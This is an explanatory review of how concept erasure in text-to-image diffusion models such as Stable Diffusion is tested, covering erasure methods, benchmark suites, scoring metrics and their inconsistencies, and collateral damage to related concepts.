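# Testing concept erasure in generative models, and how far automatically generated tests can be trusted

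## What concept erasure does and what a test of it has to show

Concept erasure means changing a trained generative model, or the way it runs, so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as a cartoon character, a painter's style, or nudity. Some researchers call it concept unlearning. Most of the work concerns text-to-image models, which turn a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Much of that work concerns Stable Diffusion, whose code and weights (the numbers set during training) anyone can download. The target concept is the one to be removed. The original model is the model before the change, and the erased model is the model after it. A retained concept is anything the erased model should still be able to draw.

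Developers train image generators on enormous collections of captioned pictures from the web, which nobody can check in full. According to *VisualErase* (2026), a recent erasure method, the trained models can therefore reproduce copyrighted artistic styles, recognizable people and explicit content. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, give privacy requirements and legal obligations as further reasons to erase concepts, and cite European and Californian legislation.

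In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) tested how well Stable Diffusion imitates artists. They showed 13 people five real works by an artist plus one more image, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. Ratings averaged 3.85 for other real works by the artist, 3.16 for real works by a similar artist, and 3.21 for Stable Diffusion's imitations. The panel was small, but on these numbers the imitations were about as convincing as a similar artist's work.

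Concept erasure has two older alternatives. A developer can clean the training data and train the model again, as happened with Stable Diffusion 2.0. That took 150,000 GPU-hours and did not eliminate nudity. On 4,703 test prompts, Gandikota and colleagues got 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4. The developer can instead add a filter that blocks unsafe images after the model has made them, but a user with the code can switch it off. Erasure is supposed to take much less computation than retraining and, where it changes the weights, to be harder to undo than a filter.

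### How a diffusion model turns text into a picture

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides Stable Diffusion into a text encoder, a denoising network and an image decoder. The text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. The denoising network generates the image in a compressed form, the latent, which starts as pure random noise. At each step the network predicts which part of the latent is noise, and the program subtracts some of it and feeds the slightly cleaner latent back in. After tens of steps, the decoder expands the latent into a picture. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so one prompt has a range of possible outputs, which matters a good deal for testing.

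The prompt enters the network through its cross-attention layers. Two matrices in each layer turn the prompt's vectors into "keys" and "values". The layer compares each region of the half-finished picture with the keys to find which words matter there, and mixes in those words' values.

A second mechanism, classifier-free guidance, makes the prompt count for more. During training the developers drop the caption at random, so the network learns to predict noise both with a text and without one. When it generates, it makes both predictions at every step and combines them:

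$$\tilde{\epsilon}(z_t, c, t) = \epsilon(z_t, t) + \alpha\,[\,\epsilon(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon(z_t, t)\,]$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent at step $t$, $c$ is the encoded prompt, and $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise. The model starts with the noise it predicts without the prompt, then adds $\alpha$ times the difference the prompt makes. The guidance scale $\alpha$ is greater than 1 (typically 7.5), so this exaggerates the prompt's effect. For the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the difference in brackets is roughly the direction that corresponds to Mickey Mouse, and several erasure methods work directly on it.

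### Three families of erasure method

Kim and Qi sort the methods into fine-tuning, closed-form editing of the weights, and intervention while the model runs.

**Fine-tuning** means training the model a little further. The standard example is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues. It needs only the name of the concept and no pictures. The program keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy. It partly denoises an image of the concept, gets two noise predictions for it from the frozen copy, one with the concept's name and one without, and builds from them a target for the second copy:

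$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t, t) - \eta\,[\,\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t, t)\,]$$

This is the guidance formula with the sign flipped. After 1,000 small updates, the words "Mickey Mouse" push the picture away from Mickey Mouse, and $\eta$ sets how strongly. The ESD-x variant changes only the cross-attention layers, so it acts mainly when the prompt names the concept, which suits erasing an artist's style. The ESD-u variant changes the other layers and is meant to remove the visual concept whatever the prompt says, which suits erasing nudity. ESD-x should therefore be weaker against prompts that describe the concept without naming it.

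**Closed-form editing** skips the training and computes new weights in one go. In Unified Concept Editing (UCE), by Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, the user writes down a set $E$ of concepts to edit and a set $P$ to preserve. The method then looks for a cross-attention matrix $W$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^{*} \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \rVert^2$$

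The first sum pulls the output for each target concept towards a substitute, $v_i^{*}$. For the artist Kelly McKernan, the substitute is the old matrix's output for the word "art". The second sum penalizes any change to the outputs for the preserved concepts. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, and the edit takes less than a minute. With 100 artists erased, the pictures still matched their prompts almost as well as before (a similarity score of 30.1, against 31.3 for the original model), but with 500 erased the score fell to 21.1.

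**Intervention while the model runs** leaves the weights unchanged. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) adds a third noise prediction to the usual two, this one for a text that describes the unwanted content. Each denoising step is steered towards the prompt and away from that text. To preserve the overall composition, the correction starts only after a warm-up period and applies only to parts of the latent where the prompt seems to be leading towards the unwanted content. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) finds the words in a prompt that pull it towards the unwanted concept and shifts their vectors away from that direction before denoising starts.

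This third family needs no training, works immediately for a new concept, and can't damage the weights. But as with filters, a user who has the weights can run the model without the intervention. This matters a lot for a model that anyone can download, though it may not matter for one that runs on a company's server.

Nearly all of this work has centered on Stable Diffusion v1.4, a model released in 2022. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents a common testing library for twelve methods from the three families, eleven of which ran on v1.4. Newer work applies erasure to other designs, such as autoregressive image generators (*Obliviate*, 2026) and flow-matching models (*FlowErase-RL*, 2026), but much of the evidence still comes from v1.4.

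### The two demands on a method

A concept erasure method has to remove the target concept and preserve the retained concepts. *SPEED* (2025) specifies these as an erasure set and a retain set. Meeting either requirement alone is trivial, since a model that outputs only blank grey images never draws Mickey Mouse, and an unmodified model keeps every other concept intact.

Erasing one concept can damage others because concepts overlap. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) gives the example of nudity, whose removal also worsens pictures of "woman" and "person". Optimizing to protect every other concept is impractical, so methods protect only a sample or a stand-in, which may not protect the rest. Stronger erasure can also do more damage. Raising ESD's erasure strength, $\eta$, from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity cases removed from 83%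 to 92%, but the drop in a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%. *Obliviate* reports that stronger erasure generally worsened images in autoregressive models too.

The first demand covers every input and every noise start, since Xue and colleagues define an erased model as one that should not produce the concept "under any test-time interaction". A single picture of Mickey Mouse shows that a model fails, provided the detector has identified him correctly, but no number of pictures without him can prove that it succeeds, because the untried inputs always outnumber the tried ones.

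A test that finds no trace of the erased concept still helps estimate how often the concept could appear. If a tester draws 500 prompts at random from a large collection, makes one picture from each, and finds no Mickey Mouse, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate for prompts from that collection is below about 0.6%. At that rate, a service that made a million such pictures could still produce 6,000 of Mickey Mouse. The test gives no bound for other kinds of prompts, including those chosen deliberately to get a forbidden picture, or for users who do something other than type a prompt.

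The ESD abstract of March 2023 claimed that the erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". That August, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) reported on seven erasure methods. For UCE, it left the edited weights unchanged and learned a new word vector from example pictures of the erased concept. Kim and Qi's survey counts this attack among those that successfully retrieved erased concepts, and adds that small changes to a prompt, even meaningless ones, can be enough to do so. The earlier tests were accurate for the prompts they used, but the abstract's claim covered far more than those prompts.

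Knowing what erasure does inside the network would help, because a mechanism could support a claim about inputs that nobody has tried. The mechanism isn't settled. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) proposes two accounts, one in which erasure makes the concept less likely and one in which it merely stops the text from guiding the model to the concept.

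### Mickey Mouse through the four parts of a test

Nearly every test of concept erasure consists of inputs, generated images, a detector and a score. For example, a developer might erase "Mickey Mouse" from Stable Diffusion v1.4, and a tester might then want to check whether the erasure worked.

A test first needs **inputs**, and it can only find failures that those inputs trigger. A direct prompt names the target. Kim and Qi give the usual template for objects as "A photo of [object class]", which here becomes "a photo of Mickey Mouse". An indirect prompt describes the target without naming it, such as "a cheerful cartoon mouse with round black ears, red shorts and white gloves". For the second demand, the tester also needs prompts for retained concepts, some close to the target (Minnie Mouse, Donald Duck, a real mouse) and some far from it (a church, a bowl of fruit).

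The tester generates several images per prompt from different noise starts, because one prompt has many possible outputs. The tester also runs the original model on the same prompts, because finding few images of the erased concept means little if the original model could hardly draw it either. In the ESD experiments, a classifier recognized only 15.6% of the original model's cassette players, so the 0.6% recognized after erasure is less impressive than it looks.

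The **detector** then decides whether the target appears in each image. It is usually a program, because checking thousands of images by hand is tedious. Xue and colleagues use NudeNet, a classifier for exposed body parts, when the target is nudity, and a vision-language model for general concepts. A vision-language model takes an image and a question, such as "Does this image show Mickey Mouse?", and its answer is recorded as 1 or 0. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, couldn't detect this target because Mickey Mouse isn't one of its classes.

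The last part of the test is the **score**, which combines the ones and zeros into an overall result. The most common score is the detection rate, the share of pictures in which the detector reports the target. Kim and Qi call it the "erasure success rate", which is confusing because a lower value means better erasure. Suppose the detector reports Mickey Mouse in 430 of 500 pictures from the original model and in 15 of 500 from the erased one. The detection rate has fallen from 86% to 3%, which a paper could fairly present as strong erasure. Xue and colleagues also apply a stricter rule, under which a way of probing the model has exposed a failure if at least one of the resulting pictures contains the target. Under that rule, the same 15 pictures show a clear failure. The pictures from the retained prompts are scored separately, so the test produces at least two numbers.

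The two readings can differ widely in practice. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase ten object classes from Stable Diffusion v1.4, one class per model. They generated 500 images of each class with the prompt "an image of a [class name]" and used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to identify the main object in each image.

| Erased class | Target recognized, original model | Target recognized, erased model | Other nine classes, original model | Other nine classes, erased model |
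|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6% | 0.4% | 75.8% | 49.4% |
| Church | 73.8% | 54.2% | 78.7% | 71.6% |
| Average of all ten | 78.2% | 12.6% | 78.2% | 63.2% |

On average the method worked, but scores on the other classes fell by 15 points. The church was mostly not erased, because the model tended to drop the crosses and keep the building. Erasing the French horn gave the best removal result but also did the most damage to the other classes. Even then, with the plainest prompt available, the classifier labelled two of the 500 images (0.4%) as French horns. The score alone can't show whether the model was still generating French horns or the classifier was wrong twice.

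## How fixed evaluation suites are built and scored

A fixed evaluation suite specifies the concepts, prompts and detector, so that anyone can run the same test on any erasure method. If every research group chose its own, nobody could compare the results. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) lists ten suites that came before its own, most with fewer than 80 concepts.

### Which concepts

UnlearnCanvas, released in 2024, was one of the first large suites. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a new method on it and lists its contents as 50 artist styles and 20 everyday objects. Each picture shows one object in one style, such as a dog painted like a Van Gogh. After erasing Van Gogh's style, a tester can check separately whether the model still paints like Monet and whether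 it still draws dogs.

The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, also from 2024, had fewer concepts but more kinds of them. Wei and colleagues count ten celebrities, ten art styles, ten copyright-protected concepts and three types of explicit content. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark covered seven erasure methods. Their toolkit compares 13, but only on explicit content, which they divide into nudity, violence and horror.

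Newer papers sometimes describe the older suites incorrectly. Wei and colleagues swap UnlearnCanvas's counts, listing 60 objects and 20 styles. In their comparison table, Chen and colleagues don't credit UnlearnCanvas with checking unrelated concepts, although two of the suite's main scores measure this.

EMMA, from December 2025, is much broader, with 206 concepts: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 company logos and seven types of harmful content. But it compares only five methods. The newer eval-unlearn library of Mansi and colleagues (September 2026) combines its 12 methods with nine scores, and other researchers can add more of either without changing the core code. The library's public leaderboard compares all 12 methods on one concept, nudity.

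Wei and colleagues randomly picked 300 of the 2,300 celebrities that their detector recognizes. They dropped those that Stable Diffusion couldn't draw reliably, then chose 50 with a balance of gender and ethnicity. They chose the logos instead by brand recognition and by how many example pictures existed. As a result, even before any erasure, the detector finds no logo in 57% of the images that the original model generates from prompts naming one.

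### Which prompts

Chen and colleagues combined four prompt collections. The largest is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), the standard list of 4,703 prompts for explicit content. Its compilers searched Lexica, a website of generated images, for 26 keywords and kept the prompts that users had written. A second collection of 404 prompts also comes from Lexica, so the two aren't really independent. The other two are 500 sentences from the message board 4chan and 30 prompts made by inserting explicit phrases into a fixed template.

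Three people then labelled each image that Stable Diffusion v1.4 made from these prompts. An automatic text rater had put all of the 4chan prompts and 10.5% of the template prompts in its most offensive band, but only 23% of the 4chan images were unsafe, compared with 76% of the template images. Many of the 4chan prompts are opinions with little to draw, so a tester who picked the most offensive-sounding prompts would have quite a weak test.

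EMMA varies the wording for each concept. For "cat", the prompts include the plain name, ten phrases such as "cute cat", ten synonyms such as "kitten", five short descriptions and five long ones. ChatGPT wrote the synonyms and descriptions, and human raters checked that the indirect prompts made sense. MACE, a method that combines closed-form edits with small add-on modules, left no detectable target in 98.6% of images when the prompt named the object, but in only 70.5% when a long description replaced the name. ESD fell from 89.7% to 61.7%, and UCE fell from 82.6% to 73.8%, which put it slightly ahead of MACE on long descriptions.

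### How many images, and from which model

A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between more prompts and more images per prompt. Chen and colleagues made one image per I2P prompt but 20 per template prompt. Wei and colleagues made 30 for every prompt. If a method fails half the time, a failure rate measured on 30 images has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. With 600 independent images, it would be about 2 points. But the 600 template images cover only 30 wordings, so they give a much less precise estimate of the failure rate on new prompts than images from 600 different prompts would.

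The random seed, a number that sets the starting noise, also affects the image. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 erasure methods on five objects, with about 200 images for each type of prompt. The original and erased models used the same seeds, so each image from an erased model has a matching image from the original, and any difference between the two comes from the erasure.

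A single suite can mix base models. EMMA runs four of its methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and the fifth, Forget-Me-Not, on v2.1. UnlearnCanvas uses v1.5 after further training on the suite's own pictures. That training teaches the model the styles and objects that the tester wants to erase, but Cheng and colleagues report that the resulting test-specific model is worse at generating ordinary photographs than the standard v1.5.

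### The standard scores

The **detection rate** measures removal. For $N$ images $x_i$ from prompts about the target $c_{\text{target}}$, and a detector $D$ that returns a concept for each image,

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\,[\,D(x_i) = c_{\text{target}}\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The rate includes the detector's mistakes. It is also an average over prompts, so 3% could mean that every prompt occasionally produces the erased concept, or that three prompts in a hundred produce it every time. In the second case, a user who finds one of those prompts can reliably get the concept back.

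**Accuracy on retained concepts** measures preservation. The tester prompts for $M$ images of other concepts and counts how often the detector finds the concept $c_j$ that prompt $j$ asked for:

$$\text{retained accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\,[\,D(x_j) = c_j\,]$$

UnlearnCanvas measures how well a model retains other concepts with two scores. After a style is erased, in-domain accuracy covers the other styles and cross-domain accuracy covers the objects. Both scores depend on which retained concepts the suite includes, and neither falls when image quality drops as long as the concept stays recognizable, so a dog with smeared fur and garish colours still counts as a dog.

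For image quality, most researchers use the **Fréchet Inception Distance (FID)**, which Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. The tester runs a set of real photographs and a set of generated images through Inception, an image-classification network, and records its internal features for each image. With $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ as the mean and covariance of the features for the real images, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ for the generated ones,

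$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\,(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance. FID is calculated without the prompts, so a model could shuffle its pictures among them and keep the same score. The score also depends heavily on the reference photographs. Wei and colleagues compare everything with COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday scenes. The original model scores 43 on their object prompts and 130 on their celebrity prompts, presumably because pictures of celebrities look little like COCO's kitchens and streets. ESD lowers the celebrity score to 84, an apparent improvement, but its accuracy on celebrities who resemble the erased one drops from 82% to 69%. ESD probably replaced some of the faces with more ordinary pictures, which are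 closer to COCO.

The **CLIP score**, which Jack Hessel and colleagues proposed in 2021, does take the prompt into account. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, whose training gives a picture and its caption similar vectors. For an image $x$ and a prompt $p$,

$$\text{CLIP score} = 100 \cdot \max\big(\cos(E_{\text{image}}(x),\, E_{\text{text}}(p)),\; 0\big)$$

where $E_{\text{image}}$ and $E_{\text{text}}$ are the two networks. Higher is better. The factor in front varies: Hessel and colleagues used 2.5, and some papers leave it out.

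The CLIP score changes very little even when pictures get clearly worse. Cheng and colleagues used 10,000 COCO captions to test SalUn, a method that finds and retrains the weights most involved in the target concept. Erasure lowered the CLIP score only from 27.8 to 27.6, but FID rose from 37 to 50 and the pictures had visible distortions. Text encoders like CLIP's also tend to treat a sentence as a bag of words, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the score may hardly change if the caption gives a dog a red collar and the model puts it on a cat.

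Researchers usually compute FID and the CLIP score on COCO captions, so both are averages over ordinary scenes. If erasing Mickey Mouse also erased Minnie Mouse, neither would likely change much.

Combining scores hides even more of the differences between methods. On UnlearnCanvas, Cheng and colleagues average removal and both kinds of retained accuracy over styles and objects. Ablating Concepts (CA), which fine-tunes the model to treat the target as a broader category, averages 78.4%, and ESD averages 77.6%. But CA fails to remove the target object in more than half of the images, while ESD removes 92% of target objects but gets the other objects right only 56% of the time.

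### One name, opposite meanings

Papers report the removal score under several names, and a higher value means better removal for some and worse removal for others. The table gives five of these scores for the earlier Mickey Mouse example, where erasure cut detections from 430 to 15 in 500 images.

| Name | Used by | What it measures | Better when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure success rate | Kim and Qi | Share of images with the target | Lower | 3% |
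| Attack success rate | Mansi and colleagues | Share of attempts that produce the target | Lower | 3% |
| Unlearning accuracy | Wang and colleagues | Share of images without the target | Higher | 97% |
| Erasing ability | Wei and colleagues | Share of images without the target | Higher | 97% |
| Erasure proportion | Chen and colleagues | Reduction relative to the original model | Higher | 96.5% |

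"Unlearning accuracy" is the most confusing of these names because its definition changes between papers. Wang and colleagues define it as the share of images that the classifier does not label as the target. Cheng and colleagues describe it as the share that the classifier does label as the target, but their results table marks higher values as better. Their wording is almost certainly a slip. When they used SalUn to erase six styles one after another, the first style's score fell from 84% to 64%, and they describe this fall as the erased concept coming back, which only makes sense if the score is the share of images without the target.

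Erasure proportion differs from the others in a more useful way, since it includes the original model:

$$\text{erasure proportion} = \frac{N_{\text{original}} - N_{\text{erased}}}{N_{\text{original}}}$$

Each $N$ is the number of images in which the detector finds the target. In EMMA's celebrity results, when short descriptions replace names, ESD scores 99.2% on erasing ability, but the unmodified model already scores 96.0% because it can't draw the right person from a description. The erasure proportion would be 80%. The proportion can also be negative, as on the 4chan prompts, where one version of ESD produced 5% more unsafe images than the original model. It becomes unstable when $N_{\text{original}}$ is small. If the original model drew the target four times, one more or one fewer image of the target after erasure changes the proportion by 25 points.

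### Does a ranking carry over?

The next table gives object-erasure results for several methods that appear in more than one comparison. "Removed" is the percentage of images without the target, and "retained" is the accuracy on other objects. The SEOT method weakens the target in the prompt's vectors while the model runs.

| Method | UnlearnCanvas: removed | UnlearnCanvas: retained | EMMA: removed | EMMA: retained | Wang and colleagues: removed | Wang and colleagues: retained |
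|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.2 | 55.8 | 89.7 | 87.8 | 80.7 | 59.2 |
| UCE | 94.3 | 39.4 | 82.6 | 93.4 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| SalUn | 86.9 | 96.4 | – | – | 93.7 | 46.5 |
| SEOT | 23.3 | 95.6 | – | – | 82.6 | 59.3 |
| CA | 46.7 | 90.1 | 16.5 | 94.4 | – | – |

The absolute numbers aren't comparable, because the suites differ in how hard their concepts are. In Wang and colleagues' test, even the original model gets only 70% of the retained concepts right. The methods should still rank in roughly the same order on both suites if the rankings reflect general differences between them, but the order mostly changes. SalUn retains other objects better than any other method on UnlearnCanvas but is the worst of these four in Wang and colleagues' test, while UCE goes from worst to best. SEOT removes less than a quarter of the targets in one suite and more than four-fifths in the other.

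Five methods, including EraseDiff, appear in both UnlearnCanvas and Wang and colleagues' test. Spearman's correlation between the two tests' rankings (1 for identical, −1 for reversed) is −0.7 for retained accuracy and −0.2 for removal. Five methods are too few to establish a negative relationship, but there is no sign of a positive one.

Part of SalUn's reversal probably comes from overlap between its training and the test. SalUn retrains on pictures of retained concepts to repair the damage it does, and Cheng and colleagues argue that researchers usually measure retention on the same concepts that a method has repaired. They have a stake in this argument because their own method doesn't use such repair. Still, SalUn's FID rose on COCO captions, which lie outside the repaired set, and this supports their argument. The overlap doesn't explain why UCE moved in the opposite direction. The two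 tests use different base models, detectors and concepts, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these differences is responsible.

Some results carry over between suites. CA is weak at removing objects in both of the suites that include it, and UCE retains other objects better than ESD in both tests on v1.4. So a suite may be useful for spotting a method that hardly works, even if its ranking of the better methods is a poor guide to how they rank elsewhere.

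The ranking of methods can change with the definition of the target concept, even when the prompts and base model stay the same. Chen and colleagues erased explicit content from v1.4 using three keyword lists and tested each resulting model on the I2P prompts. The table shows erasure proportions for four methods. AdvUnlearn is a fine-tuning method that trains against prompts designed to bring the concept back, and SLD-Max is the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion.

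| Keywords that define the target | ESD-u | UCE | AdvUnlearn | SLD-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nudity" | 72.1% | 48.6% | 81.6% | 93.8% |
| Four words for nudity | 64.0% | 64.6% | 72.1% | 97.0% |
| Fourteen words for nudity, violence and horror | 6.4% | 23.3% | 70.5% | 91.8% |

ESD-u beats UCE by a wide margin with one keyword, ties with it at four, and loses badly at fourteen. Part of the drop occurs because the last row also counts violent and horrific images as failures, and ESD-u removes little horror even when horror is its only target. But a reader who saw only that row would conclude that ESD-u is useless against explicit content, even though it looks fairly good in the first row.

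### What shared settings fix, and what they don't

A shared suite makes it easier to find the source of a difference between two methods. In eval-unlearn, every method runs through the same pipeline, and the program saves the full settings with each result. Mansi and colleagues also pin each method to a particular version of its code so that others can repeat the run.

EMMA's timing results show what can go wrong without a common pipeline. Wei and colleagues report that erased models take two to ten times as long as the original to make an image. This is odd for methods like UCE, which only change the values of existing weights and so add no computation. UCE's time also ranges from 5 to 20 seconds per image, depending on the type of concept. Chen and colleagues found almost identical times for all the fine-tuning methods they ran. The slowdown in EMMA is probably due more to the software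 that came with each method than to erasure.

Even with a shared pipeline, evaluators must decide how to tune each method. Chen and colleagues used the general settings that each method's developers recommend, and they attribute ESD-u's poor result partly to this choice, because ESD-u needs different settings for different concepts. Their test may therefore understate what ESD-u can do, but it is arguably realistic, since a user who wants to erase a new concept has no tuned settings either. Tuned and untuned results are useful for different questions, and a leaderboard with one number per method can show only one of them.

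Evaluations that compare many methods still test few concepts. Among those with 12 or 13 methods, the eval-unlearn leaderboard covers nudity, Chen and colleagues' toolkit covers three themes, and Wang and colleagues' main test covers five objects. Four of those objects are animals and the fifth is a castle, so the test's averages mostly reflect results for animals. EMMA tests five methods on 206 concepts.

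The base models are also old, and a method that edits the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion v1.4 may have no equivalent layers to edit in a newer design. Mansi and colleagues plan to add later versions of Stable Diffusion and more concepts.

Finally, developers can see the prompts in advance. I2P has been public since 2022, and both Chen and colleagues and eval-unlearn use it. If a developer adjusts a method until it scores well on I2P, the method is partly fitted to those 4,703 prompts, and its score will overstate how well it does on others. If developers had tuned their methods on prompts that name the target, we would expect EMMA's gap between names and descriptions. But the gap is weak evidence of tuning, because a method that acts on the link between a name and a picture would show the same gap without it.

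EraseBench and SEE add related concepts, M-ErasureBench adds inputs other than text, and EraseEval uses prompts from a language model. These new kinds of test item help for a while, but once they are public, developers can tune their methods to them too. Three of eval-unlearn's nine scores use search programs to generate hostile prompts instead of relying on a fixed list. A developer who knows which programs the suite runs can still train a method to resist those in particular.

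## Measuring damage to concepts that should remain

Averages over COCO captions can hide damage to concepts close to the target, such as the loss of Minnie Mouse when Mickey is erased. If one caption in 200 mentions an animal similar to a horse, and a model with "horse" erased fails on all of these captions, its overall success rate drops by only half a percentage point.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, found this kind of damage when they erased the tench, a freshwater fish, from Stable Diffusion v1.4. With AdvUnlearn, FID on COCO barely changed (14.1 to 14.3) and the CLIP score fell only from 31.4 to 30.9. But when they prompted for "freshwater", the share of pictures that the detector recognized as freshwater fell from 95% to 66%. When they erased Van Gogh's style with MACE, FID improved from 14.1 to 12.6, while the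 share for "stars" fell from 89% to 5%. The CLIP score also dropped, to 28.6, but that drop doesn't show that stars were what the pictures had lost.

### Which concepts need their own scores

To find this damage, a tester has to pick concepts related to the target, and concepts can be related in several ways.

| Relation to the target | Target | Concept to test | Should it remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
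| Neighbour in meaning | lock | key | Yes |
| Look-alike | cat | tiger | Yes |
| Broader category | car | vehicle | Yes |
| Narrower category | car | red car | Usually not |
| Usual companion | tench | freshwater | Yes |

One concept can fit several rows. A donkey, for example, is close to a horse in both meaning and looks. Scoring each row separately still helps show what a method has disturbed. If it damages the model's ability to generate keys along with locks, it has probably disturbed an association between words. If it damages the ability to generate tigers, the cause could also be disturbed visual features.

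Categories narrower than the target are the hardest to judge, because researchers disagree about whether they should survive. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) expect everything below the target in the category tree to be erased too, so erasing cars should also erase red cars. Wang and colleagues count labradors, beagles and huskies as neighbours that should survive when "dog" is erased. A method that removed every kind of dog would do perfectly under the first rule and terribly under the second. The right rule depends on what the developer wants to remove.

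### How much related concepts suffer

*Erasing More Than Intended* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, a benchmark of over 100 concepts arranged in groups of related ones. The researchers collected the concepts using language models and existing category lists, then dropped those that image generators couldn't draw reliably. Each concept has more than ten prompts, and each prompt is used to generate ten images. CLIP then classifies each image by what it shows.

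They tested five methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4. One, Receler, trains small add-on modules against prompts designed to bring the target back. The table shows how often CLIP recognized the requested concept. Only object targets are included in the target column, where lower is better.

| Model | Target object | Look-alike objects | Similar artists | Paired concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
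| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

Accuracy fell most on artists. Receler lost about two-thirds of the original model's accuracy on painters who resemble the erased one. It did almost as badly on a group that includes guppies and koi after "goldfish" was erased, where accuracy fell from 92.1% to 36.7%. Amara and colleagues call this group "subset-superset", but a guppy is neither a kind of goldfish nor a broader category, so the group doesn't really test what its name suggests.

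UCE kept related concepts best, but it also left the target recognizable in 42% of the object images. Because a recognizable picture can still be distorted, the researchers also scored the images with a model trained on people's ratings of generated images, which gives higher scores to pictures with fewer distortions. After "cat" was erased, this score fell from 87.7 to 72.4 for UCE, slightly below MACE (73.5) and AdvUnlearn (74.6). So a tiger generated after erasure with UCE is more likely to be recognizable, but it may have distortions such as misplaced legs.

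A small human study gave similar results. Eleven people from the researchers' institution each compared 50 pairs of images of retained concepts, with one image in each pair from the original model and the other from an erased model. They preferred the original model's images for overall quality and for having fewer distortions. They also preferred them for matching the text, but this preference was closer to neutral for UCE.

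The SEE benchmark of Saha and colleagues covers categories and attributes more systematically. It starts with 79 everyday objects in 11 broader categories. Each prompt names an object and can add a size, a colour and a material, as in "small red metallic chair". Each attribute has three options or can be left out, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. With four images per prompt, each model produces 20,224 images.

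The researchers tested UCE, MACE, ESD, AdvUnlearn, RECE and SPM. RECE repeats a closed-form edit after searching for word vectors that still produce the target, and SPM inserts small adapters that block it. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, accuracy on the concepts to erase fell from 93% to between 23% and 34%. Accuracy on everything else fell from 92% to 67% for UCE and to between 53% and 58% for the other five. When they replaced CLIP as the detector with any of three vision-language models, no erased model's figure changed by more than three points, so the damage probably isn't just caused by the choice of detector.

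The damage was greatest for concepts close to the erased one. For example, erasing "red car" also affected "red bus". Yet after a broad category such as "vehicle" was erased, prompts for its members, such as "car", still produced the erased category in more than 80% of cases across six categories.

SEE also tests for attribute leakage, where a property from the prompt ends up on the wrong object. For example, the tester erases "couch" and asks for a blue couch and a potted plant. If the plant comes out blue, the attribute has leaked. Unmodified models make this mistake too, but Saha and colleagues report that erasure increased it by 17% to 26%, depending on the method. Presumably the word "blue" still affects the picture after "couch" has stopped working, and the colour goes to whatever is left. An ordinary accuracy score would miss this because it counts a blue plant as a plant.

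### Harmless things that appear with the target

Pictures of nudity contain people, and a developer who erases nudity normally wants to keep the people. Kim and colleagues call such concepts CARE, for "co-occurring associated retained concepts". Their CARE score uses one per target: "person" for nudity, "stars" for Van Gogh and "freshwater" for the tench. The erased model generates $S$ images $x_s$ from prompts for the chosen concept $w^{*}$. CLIP then compares each image with $w^{*}$ and with a set $O$ of 80 everyday object names:

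$$\text{CARE score} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbb{1}\Big[\text{CLIP}(x_s,w^{*}) = \max_{w\in\{w^{*}\}\cup O}\text{CLIP}(x_s,w)\Big]$$

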